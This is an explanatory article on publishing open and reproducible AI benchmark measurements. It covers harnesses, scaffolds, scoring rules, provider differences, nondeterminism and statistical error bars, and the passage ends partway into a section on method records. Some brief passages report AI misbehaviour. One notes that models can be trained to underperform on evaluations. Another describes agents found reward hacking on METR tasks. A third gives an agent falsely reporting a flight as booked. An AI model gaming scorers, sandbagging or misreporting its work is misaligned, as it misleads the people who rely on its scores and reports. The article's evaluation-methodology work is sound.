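# Publishing open and reproducible measurements of AI capabilities

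## What a capability measurement is, and what "open" and "reproducible" mean

A capability measurement is a score for how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system performs a defined set of tasks, together with the method that produced the score. Most published measurements of language models, the systems that take in text and produce text, come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface that surveyors used as a reference point for elevations. Unlike that fixed groove, an AI score changes with the wording of the question, the software that sends it to the system and the rule for marking the answer.

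A measurement is open to the extent that outsiders can obtain its method and results, and reproducible to the extent that they get the same result when they repeat it.

### From one question to a percentage

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, with its answer or test if it has one. An invented example is "Which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Mars?", with four possible answers (oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, argon) and a key that marks carbon dioxide as correct. The harness is the software that sends items to a model, collects the outputs and scores them. It first turns the item into a prompt, which is the exact text the model receives. The prompt may list the options under letters or leave them out, and it may include a few solved examples before the question. The harness then calls the model with particular settings, such as how much randomness goes into its choice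 of words and how long the reply may be.

The output may be just "C" or three paragraphs that end in "carbon dioxide". A scorer, meaning the rule, program or second model that turns an output into a mark, has to find the answer in it. This is difficult because many different sentences can express the same correct answer, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*). Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem by restricting the answers. They also allow a second way of scoring that doesn't require the model to write anything.

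A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives, at each point, a probability for every possible next token. The harness can use this to compute the probability of an answer $y$, made of $m$ tokens, after a prompt $x$:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

The scorer takes the answer with the highest summed log-probability as the model's choice. Each further token lowers the sum, so long answers tend to lose to short ones, and some harnesses correct for this by dividing by the answer's length in tokens or bytes. Suppose the correct answer is "carbon dioxide", and the model gives its two tokens probabilities of 0.21 and 0.90. It gives "nitrogen", a single token, 0.20, and the other answers are far behind. The sums are −1.61 for nitrogen and −1.67 for carbon dioxide, so the scorer marks the item wrong. Dividing by the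 number of tokens raises carbon dioxide to −0.83 and leaves nitrogen at −1.61, so the scorer marks the item right, even though the model's probabilities are the same.

The percentage is then an average of ones and zeros, so 730 correct items out of 1,000 make 73%. The score also depends on how the average is taken. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, covers 57 subjects of unequal size, so an average over all questions differs from an average of the 57 subject scores. The official script averages over all questions, and Biderman and colleagues put the difference between the two methods at several percentage points.

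### What an agent task adds

An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools instead of giving one reply. In a made-up example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent has to fix a program that lets people log in with an empty password. The item consists of a description of the fault, the program and the tests that a correct fix will pass.

A scaffold is the software around the model that lets it act as an agent. It consists of tools, prompts, memory and a loop. The scaffold passes the task to the model, and the model replies with a command, such as one to open a file or change a line. The scaffold runs the command in an execution environment, normally a sealed-off computer with the program installed, and returns the result to the model. The loop repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. The scorer then runs tests to check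 whether the program now rejects empty and missing passwords.

A transcript is the full record of one attempt, including its inputs, outputs, tool calls and score. It can be misleading if read alone. For example, a flight-booking agent's final output may be "Your flight is booked" when the airline's database contains no reservation. Agent scorers therefore often check the environment as well as the text.

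Anthropic calls the harness an "evaluation harness" and the scaffold an "agent harness", which can be confusing, but it is right that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. Results also vary between attempts. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task has about a 42% chance of succeeding in all of three attempts and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three, so a developer could truthfully report any of these numbers.

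Choosing a scaffold and a number of attempts is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget. How far to standardise elicitation depends on the purpose of the measurement. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends that scoring always be the same across models, but that prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Evaluators who adjust a prompt from run to run should document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. These notes belong in the method record, which contains everything needed to run a measurement again, including the model version, items, prompts, settings, software versions, scorer and analysis.

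### Three kinds of check

Re-analysis means computing the result again from the published outputs. It needs no access to the model and little computing power, and it can catch arithmetic errors, misapplied scoring rules and items dropped without disclosure. A rerun means running the same method on the same model again to get new outputs, which also tests whether the first result was due to chance and whether the method record is complete.

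Replication means testing the same claim with new items or an independently built method. It can expose faults that a rerun would repeat. One such fault is contamination, in which exposure to test items or answers, in training or during the test, raises a model's score without raising its ability.

The wider scientific vocabulary fits these checks only loosely. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results with "the same input data, computational steps, methods, code, and conditions of analysis", and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that address the same question but each collect their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Under its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020),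 an independent group reproduces a result when it uses the original team's software, data and scripts, and replicates it when it develops its own. ACM swapped the two terms in 2020, so they have the opposite meanings on badges from before mid-May of that year.

Both sets of definitions are general, and fitting them to model tests takes some interpretation:

| Check | What stays the same | What is new | National Academies | ACM, since 2020 |
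|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analysis | Items and outputs | The calculation | Reproducibility | Reproduced |
| Rerun | Model, items, harness, settings | The outputs | Reproducibility, if a model call counts as a computational step | Reproduced |
| Replication with new items | The claim, often the harness | Items and outputs | Replicability | No exact match if the authors' harness is still in use |
| Replication with an independently built method | The claim, sometimes the items | Harness, scorer and outputs | Replicability, if the items are new as well | Replicated, if nothing comes from the authors |

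*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) calls a result "robust" when it holds under a different analysis of the same data, for instance with rewritten code, and "generalisable" when it holds after both the data and the analysis change. The National Academies use "generalizability" to describe whether a result applies to other contexts or populations. A reader who sees any of these words in a model announcement has to look up or guess what the writer meant.

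Definitions of reproducibility also differ in how closely the second result must match the first. The National Academies expect near bitwise agreement in many cases, which is fair for a re-analysis but unrealistic for a rerun of a model whose output is partly random. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* has a looser rule that suits reruns better. Results should agree within a tolerance acceptable for that type of experiment, and any differences should not change the main claims.

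### The parts of openness

A publisher can release some parts of a measurement and keep others back, so "open" says little until one knows which parts it covers.

The method description records what the evaluators did so that a reader can judge whether the test suits the claim, but written accounts leave things out. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce results from 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5%. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not respond. Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that authors with sound results may have been readier to help, but a gap that wide still suggests that the papers left out much of the information needed to reproduce their results.

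Code supplies much of what is missing. It includes the harness, the scorer and, for agents, the scaffold and environment set-up. Biderman and colleagues ask for the exact evaluation code wherever possible, because full prompts are necessary but not sufficient for reproduction. The test items, with their answers or tests, are separate from the code. Some benchmarks rely on held-out items, which their owners keep from the public and, as far as possible, from developers.

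Transcripts show what the model did on each item. Analysis data include only a table of marks by item and attempt, with any exclusions. A reader can use this table to recompute the score without seeing the model's output.

If a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are published, anyone with enough hardware can run it indefinitely. Access through an API, a connection to a model on the developer's machines, lasts only as long as the developer allows. Many APIs also withhold token probabilities, according to Biderman and colleagues, so the second way of scoring the Mars question can't be used with them.

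### Three awkward cases

A benchmark's procedure can be open while the evidence for any particular score is mostly closed. This happens when the owner publishes all the code but keeps the items secret. Outsiders can check the scorer for errors, and they can do a replication by writing their own items and running them through the same harness, but they cannot rerun the original test. The owner will probably withhold transcripts too, because they would reveal the items. A table of marks under anonymous item numbers would still allow a re-analysis of the average.

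The reverse case is a developer that reports a high agent score on public items but does not disclose its scaffold. Anyone can attempt the same items with the same model, but if they score 15 points lower, they can't tell whether their scaffold is weaker or the developer's claim is inflated. If the developer released the agent's finished repairs, outsiders could run the public tests on them and verify the score without knowing how the agent produced them. They still couldn't tell how much of the performance came from the model rather than the scaffold.

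In the last case everything is public except the model, which its developer has withdrawn. Re-analysis remains possible as long as the files survive, so a reader can still check the transcripts for faulty items or bad marking. But nobody can rerun the test or replicate the original claim, since the claim was about that model. Biderman and colleagues describe a more severe case with Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla, which were never public. The developers of the first Llama model had to copy those models' scores from technical reports because they couldn't run them under Llama's own test conditions. Saved outputs would have helped, though only on the benchmarks that the original developers had chosen to run. A withdrawn model with a full set of transcripts is thus an open measurement that nobody can rerun. Conversely, an auditor with private access may successfully rerun a test that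 is entirely hidden from the public.

### Where the practice came from

Benchmarks are much older than the concern with publishing them properly. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) cites a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and ImageNet, the image-classification test that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012.

Organised pressure for reproducibility in machine learning began around 2019. Researchers proposed a reproducibility checklist at the NeurIPS conference in late 2018, and the 2019 conference required authors to fill it in. The conference also expected, but did not require, accepted papers with new algorithms to come with code. Pineau and colleagues found that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% to nearly 75% in a year, but they reported no conclusive evidence that the papers were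 better. About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful.

Shared harnesses followed, starting in 2021. Researchers using one of them, lm-eval, could name a task and a software version instead of describing the whole procedure.

Two years later, in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023), Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues asked researchers to publish every recorded result for each system on each item, along with information about the items. They gave the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Outsiders can find such patterns only with results for each item, and Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which just 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported them. The practice has been slow to spread. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices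 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, still described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### Who relies on published scores

Researchers use scores as baselines for their own work. To check that a baseline and their own score came from the same prompts, settings and scorer, they need code and transcripts more than a written description.

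NIST (2026) counts business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. These buyers need to know whether the version, scaffold and computing budget behind a score match the product on sale, and whether the test items resemble the work it will do. They mostly see first-party results, which the model's developer produced, in the developer's own publicity. Biderman and colleagues write that "Evaluations are not just scorecards: they are advertisements". Eriksson and colleagues mention an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI, and few customers will run a model that way. Third-party results, which come from someone other than the developer, remove the conflict of interest, but buyers still have to check whether the tested setup and items match their own use.

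Regulators have begun to write benchmarks into law. Eriksson and colleagues find a role for them in the European Union's AI Act, both in the accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems (Article 15) and in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk (Article 51 and Annex XIII). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the Act's Code of Practice for such models requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Regulators also have to consider that a score may be too low, because weak elicitation can hide a dangerous capability and developers can train a model to underperform on purpose. They therefore need the elicitation record and, ideally, a rerun by someone else, though neither has to be public.

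Forecasters who extrapolate from past scores need those scores to be comparable over time. If the benchmark's owner corrected faulty items between two measurements, or developers went from one attempt per item to ten, part of the trend comes from the change in method. Forecasters can correct for this only if a record of the method behind each old score is still available, preferably with the result for each item.

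## Why the same test gives different scores

In 2023 readers of a public model ranking noticed that LLaMA, Meta's family of open language models, scored far lower there on the multiple-choice test MMLU than in Meta's paper. The ranking belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the company traced the gap by running three public implementations of MMLU on the same models: the original code from the Berkeley team that created the test, Stanford's harness HELM, and lm-eval, the shared harness of the non-profit EleutherAI, which the ranking used.

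| Model | HELM | Original code | lm-eval, January 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7% | 63.6% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3% | 58.4% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6% | 26.2% | 33.3% |

The prompts differed only slightly. HELM and the original code opened with a line naming the subject, which lm-eval left out, and lm-eval put the word "Choices" before the options. All three showed the model five solved examples before the question.

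The scoring rules differed much more. The original code compared the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D and took the most likely of the four, even if some other word was more probable. HELM let the model write its answer and marked it correct only if it was the right letter. The lm-eval harness chose the complete answer, letter and text together, with the highest summed log-probability. Under that last rule, the score depends on how probable the wording of each option is to the model, as well as on the model's ability to identify the right one. Hugging Face didn't vary the prompt and the scoring rule separately, so we don't know exactly how much each contributed, but the scoring rule looks like the main cause.

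The differences between columns varied by model, so no fixed correction would have converted one column into another. LLaMA 65B lost 15 points under lm-eval, while GPT-NeoX-20B, which was close to the 25% expected from guessing, gained seven. Falcon 40B scored lower than LLaMA 65B in two columns and higher in the third.

EleutherAI's contributors soon removed this discrepancy by changing lm-eval to match the original code, but it was not the only one in those years. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites outside researchers who measured 65.22% for a Gemini model, while Google's paper reported 71.8%, both with five solved examples. It also says that many developers published too little about their prompts for anyone to recreate them. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, found that small changes to tests such as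 MMLU, like reordering the answer choices, were enough to change how models ranked.

### Prompts, answer extraction and sampling settings

Newer models are less sensitive to wording, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared how four popular code libraries run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each library uses a different prompt. Only some prompts tell the model to think step by step, and two require the last line to follow an exact format. One library also changes its system message, the standing instruction that precedes the question, from model to model.

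The four libraries also have different default temperatures (0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1). Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At 0 the model always takes the most probable next token, and at 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

Epoch AI then ran gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. The results therefore provide no evidence that the prompt mattered for this model. An effect of two or three points is still possible, because 198 questions are too few to detect one.

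A prompt can also affect the score through answer extraction. For multiple-choice tests, the scorer is typically a regular expression, a search pattern that looks for something like "Answer:" followed by a letter. If a model reasons correctly and ends with "so option (C) must be right", a strict pattern misses the answer and the item is marked wrong, though a more tolerant pattern would accept it. A second model often marks free-text answers, and in tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, a second model plays the customer. Epoch AI warns that the choice of this second model can have a sizeable effect. This is unsurprising in tau-bench, since a more helpful customer makes the task easier.

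Limits on output length matter more than they used to, because current models may write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. The larger gpt-oss model needs over 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond. A harness with a lower limit cuts the model off mid-reasoning and records a wrong answer.

### Scaffolds and execution environments

In agent tests, the prompt is only one part of the scaffold, and the other parts can change the score much more. The standard example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from public Python projects that the agent must fix so that the project's tests pass. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives a range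 of roughly 55% to 72% across three scaffolds, read from Epoch AI's chart.

Brand and Denain (2025) explain such gaps in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* One scaffold, SWE-agent, has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editor that checks code for errors as the model writes it, which helps more than an ordinary command line. Other scaffolds generate several candidate fixes and submit the best. But in Epoch AI's own runs, some models often failed items because they couldn't call the tools correctly. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with those tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. Brand and Denain add that developers train their models with some scaffolds in mind more than others, so a scaffold that suits one model can put another at a disadvantage.

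These figures come from 2024 and 2025 models. By September 2026, the eight leading models on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) all scored between 93.4% and 97% with the same simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so a better scaffold could add only a few points. Epoch AI had already noted that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. Scaffolds could still matter as much as before on harder tests, where scores are far below the maximum.

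The execution environment also changes scores, because some problems don't run in it. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 problems for several of its models because of infrastructure trouble, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI uses 484. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the other 16 include tests that need a network connection and projects whose listed software versions conflict. These exclusions have a small effect. Leaving out the 16 would raise a model's score by at most 3.2 points, if it solved every other problem and none of those, and the actual difference for GPT-5 Mini was 0.1 points.

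Faults that remain in the environment can do more harm. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail depending on the operating system or Python version, so a correct fix could be marked wrong. Leaks can instead inflate scores. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench in an environment that apparently still contained the project's later history, where the model could look up the human programmers' fix. Epoch AI deletes that history and blocks network access to prevent such leaks.

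The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the hardware and computing resources used for its runs because infrastructure may affect coding results. Such records are also useful when an evaluator changes its own setup. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified together, and scores rose significantly. It gave the new setup a new version number, reran key models and removed the older results from its default chart. Without those steps, the chart would have shown sudden progress in early 2026 that was partly due to the new setup.

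### Who serves the model

A model may not behave as its developer intended when an evaluator reaches it through an API, and the choice between two interfaces to the same model can change its score. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's report of gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the common standard one.

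An open-weight model's score can also depend on the provider, because many companies rent out access to the same published weights. When Epoch AI tested several of these models on GPQA-Diamond and changed only the provider, scores differed for every model. Zhipu's GLM-4.6 had the widest published spread. According to The Decoder's reading of the chart of these results, it scored around 80% through the best of 15 providers and below 40% through the worst two.

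Much of that spread reflects a decision about scoring. Epoch AI averaged four runs, retried each failed request up to three times and then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. Under this rule, a provider that returned nothing for half the questions would cut an 80% model's score to 40%, even if the answers it did return were as accurate as usual. Several providers refused requests because of rate limits, and others sent back empty or truncated replies. The results show what an unwary evaluator would have recorded, but they aren't evidence that the model reasons half as well on one company's machines as on another's. For its regular published results, Epoch AI normally clears such errors before reporting a score.

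The design has other limits. It used four runs, fewer than the 8 to 32 that Epoch AI describes as usual for this benchmark. It also left out providers whose token limits were too low for a given model, so the chart omits some of the worst cases. The results date from 2025, and providers fix their faults over time. The new GLM-4.6 fared noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3, which matters because evaluators most want to test new models.

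Silent faults are more worrying than refused requests, because a rate-limit error is at least visible in the log. Some providers cut replies off at a lower limit than they advertised. Requests for gpt-oss sent through the OpenRouter service to Amazon Bedrock lost the reasoning-effort setting, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same performance. An evaluator would discover this only by comparing the levels or trying to match a known score.

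### Numerical differences in serving

A model often gives different replies to the same prompt even when the evaluator fixes the scorer, settings and provider and sets the temperature to 0, which should make the replies identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why.

Computers store most numbers in these calculations with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model performs an enormous number of such sums for every token.

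Thinking Machines shows that a language model's results vary mainly because of changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The software splits its sums differently for small and large batches to keep all the graphics processor's cores busy, which changes the rounding. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, so their requests can affect the rounding in yours. A common explanation is that the processor's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but this is mostly wrong for language models. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gives results that are identical down to the last bit.

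The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Each new token depends on the text before it, so the replies drift further apart after such a split.

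The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the software runs more slowly. In a trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on standard software and 42 seconds on the faster of two corrected versions. People who run open weights themselves can choose the slower software, but customers of a commercial API have to use whatever the provider runs. Even the corrected software guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software versions, so the method record should include both.

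Thinking Machines compared the wording of replies but didn't mark them, so its experiment doesn't show how much a benchmark score would change. "Queens" and "New York City" would probably get the same mark. An early difference has more chances to change the outcome in a long chain of reasoning or an agent run. There is no obvious reason for rounding to favour right answers over wrong ones, so it most likely adds some random variation between runs. Averaging reduces this variation, which makes it easier to handle than a faulty provider.

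### Telling noise from a real difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool of similar questions. The score on the draw is an estimate of the score on the pool, and the standard error describes how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value. For items marked right or wrong, with a proportion $p$ correct out of $n$ independent items, it is

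$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a score of 77%, the middle of Epoch AI's range for gpt-oss, the standard error on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions is $\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.23 / 198} \approx 0.030$, or 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 71% to 83%. Two models that score 75% and 79% may well be equally good.

The three points combine two kinds of luck. One is which questions happened to be in the benchmark, and the other is how the model happened to answer them on this run. Miller separates the two. Let $x_i$ be the model's average score on item $i$ over many attempts, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of its score around that average. Then the variance of the benchmark score $\hat{\mu}$ is

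$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

At one extreme, a model that always gets the same 77% of the questions right and the rest wrong will score 77% on every run, and its whole standard error comes from the choice of questions. At the other extreme, a model with a 77% chance of getting each question right has no variation between questions, and its score will move by about three points from run to run.

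In Epoch AI's test of prompts, every setting used the same 198 questions, so luck with the questions affected all settings equally. The interval of plus or minus six points is therefore wider than needed for comparing them. It is better to judge the differences against the variation between repeated runs of one setting. Epoch AI found that this variation also covered about the same range, so its conclusion stands.

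Repeating the test reduces only the second kind of luck. With $K$ answers per question, the second term shrinks to $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K$ and the first doesn't change. In Miller's example, where the model's chances of answering the questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. A common mistake is to treat four runs of the same 198 questions as 792 independent results, which would wrongly halve the standard error to 1.5 points.

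Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce this variation, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. At temperature 0, a model will always correctly answer a true-or-false question that it had a 60% chance of getting right at temperature 1, and will always miss one that it had a 40% chance of getting right. Variation between runs becomes variation between items, which repeating the test can't reduce. In the evenly spread example, the variance between items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The expected score can also change, even though the model is the same. If the chances are spread evenly from one third to 1, it rises from 67% to 75%. Where a single token gives the answer, Miller recommends using the model's probability for the correct token as the score, which eliminates variation between runs.

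The simple formula also assumes that the items are independent, and many aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage tends to miss several questions. Miller calls these groups of related questions clusters and adds a correction for how strongly scores within a cluster are correlated. On results from Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error for DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the number of items, the 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. SWE-bench Verified may have a similar problem, as nearly half of its items come from one project, the web framework Django.

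When the aim is to compare two models, one can do better than to set two separate intervals side by side. Models tend to find the same questions hard. If both took the same items, an analyst can subtract one model's mark from the other's on each item and calculate the standard error of those differences. The same result follows from the two standard errors and the correlation $r$ between the marks:

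$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Suppose model A scores 77% on GPQA-Diamond and model B scores 70%, with standard errors of 3.0 and 3.3 points. If we treat the results as independent, the seven-point gap has a standard error of 4.4 points and a 95% interval from about −2 to +16, so it could be chance. If the two models' marks on each item have a correlation of 0.5, the paired standard error is 3.1 points and the interval runs from about +1 to +13, which supports the claim that A is better. Readers can run this paired test only if they have the marks for each item, or at least their correlation. If the developers publish only totals, readers have to use the weaker unpaired test.

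Even with pairing, a very small benchmark can miss real differences between models. Under Miller's assumptions about how scores vary, a test with 198 questions and one answer per question can reliably detect only differences of at least about 13 points. "Reliably" here means four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equal. Ten answers per question lower the minimum to 7.5 points. Detecting a three-point difference takes nearly 1,000 questions, even without any variation between runs.

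By this standard, some of the earlier differences are clearly real. SWE-bench Verified has about 500 items, and with scores around 65%, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about three points even without pairing. The shifts of 11 and 15 points from changing the scaffold are therefore well beyond chance. The 40-point spread of GLM-4.6 across providers is about nine standard errors. However, error bars don't predict such effects, because they cover only the variation expected from other questions or another run under the same setup. A developer can therefore publish a narrow and correct interval around a score that a different scaffold would move by 15 points.

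### "A beats B" and "A can do X"

Whether a difference in setup counts as an error depends on what the score is used to show. The clearest recent example is the testing of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and its score compares how many actions an agent needs with how many people needed. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra on a set of games that it doesn't fully publish, using two different pieces of software. It calls them harnesses, although they also serve as scaffolds.

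The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for all developers, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation grows too long it condenses the older part, a process known as compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort:

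| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. The better result also cost less, about $17,300 compared with $26,100. Effort level affects scores a great deal in the first column but hardly at all in the second, where Astra with no reasoning effort still beats every result from the Standard harness.

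OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) helps explain this by examining the low scores of the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in this finding, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with it.

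Both of Astra's scores are sound, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model achieves with the memory features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely shared comparison, which the site had also published, set Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now defines both harnesses.

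OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises evaluators who want to show that one system beats another to keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and to use either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand. Its example is METR, a non-profit that estimates the longest tasks, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. METR uses a small set of scaffolds for all models, and when it moved to new software and added tasks, it retested models under the new setup.

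A shared setup can still favour one model over another. If it lacks a feature that model A depends on and model B doesn't, B may win there and lose everywhere else, so the claim should be "B beats A under this setup". The playbook suggests Codex CLI, OpenAI's open-source coding tool, as a possible common harness for coding agents. OpenAI's competitors could reasonably object, since Brand and Denain point out that developers optimise their models for particular scaffolds. Using a fixed set of several scaffolds reduces the problem but costs more to run.

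The claim that A can do X calls for strong elicitation. Evaluators should use the best scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user might reasonably have, and report what they used. The playbook cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents attacked a simulated computer network. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest budget. A result like that is a lower bound on what the model can do, so the report should describe it as performance at that budget, not as the model's limit.

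A low score is weak evidence that a model can't do something, because the score also depends on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% on the public games reflected the harness as much as the model, so it didn't establish that the model was incapable of learning them. A low success rate can also be misleading when failed attempts are cheap. If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds one time in 20, the expected cost of a success is $1,000, which an attacker may well be able to afford. The playbook therefore calls for reporting the expected cost per success where evaluators can measure it.

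Even with more elicitation, a high score isn't always a safe lower bound on capability, because an agent can earn marks without doing the task. The playbook describes how METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which the agent exploits a shortcut in the task or the scorer. When METR no longer counted those as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

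## What to release with a score, and how much is released in practice

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe spending an afternoon trying and failing to work out which of two SWE-bench Verified scores to cite. The scores came from separate reports and were about ten points apart for what looked like the same model. The tests had used different scaffolds, and the maintainers of one scaffold had since moved its version label to newer code, which made it hard to recover the version that was tested. A complete method record would have shown whether the two scores were comparable.

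### The method record, field by field

The record starts with the exact model version, because the names of API models are often aliases. A developer can point an alias such as "gpt-4o" to a new model without notice, so two papers written six months apart may have tested different models under one name. If the second score is lower and neither paper gives a version, nobody can tell whether the model changed or one of the measurements is wrong. The record also includes the access route, which is the company and interface that served the model or, for open weights, the inference engine (the program that runs the model). Engines differ in details such as how they recognise the end of a reply, and these differences can change what an agent does next.

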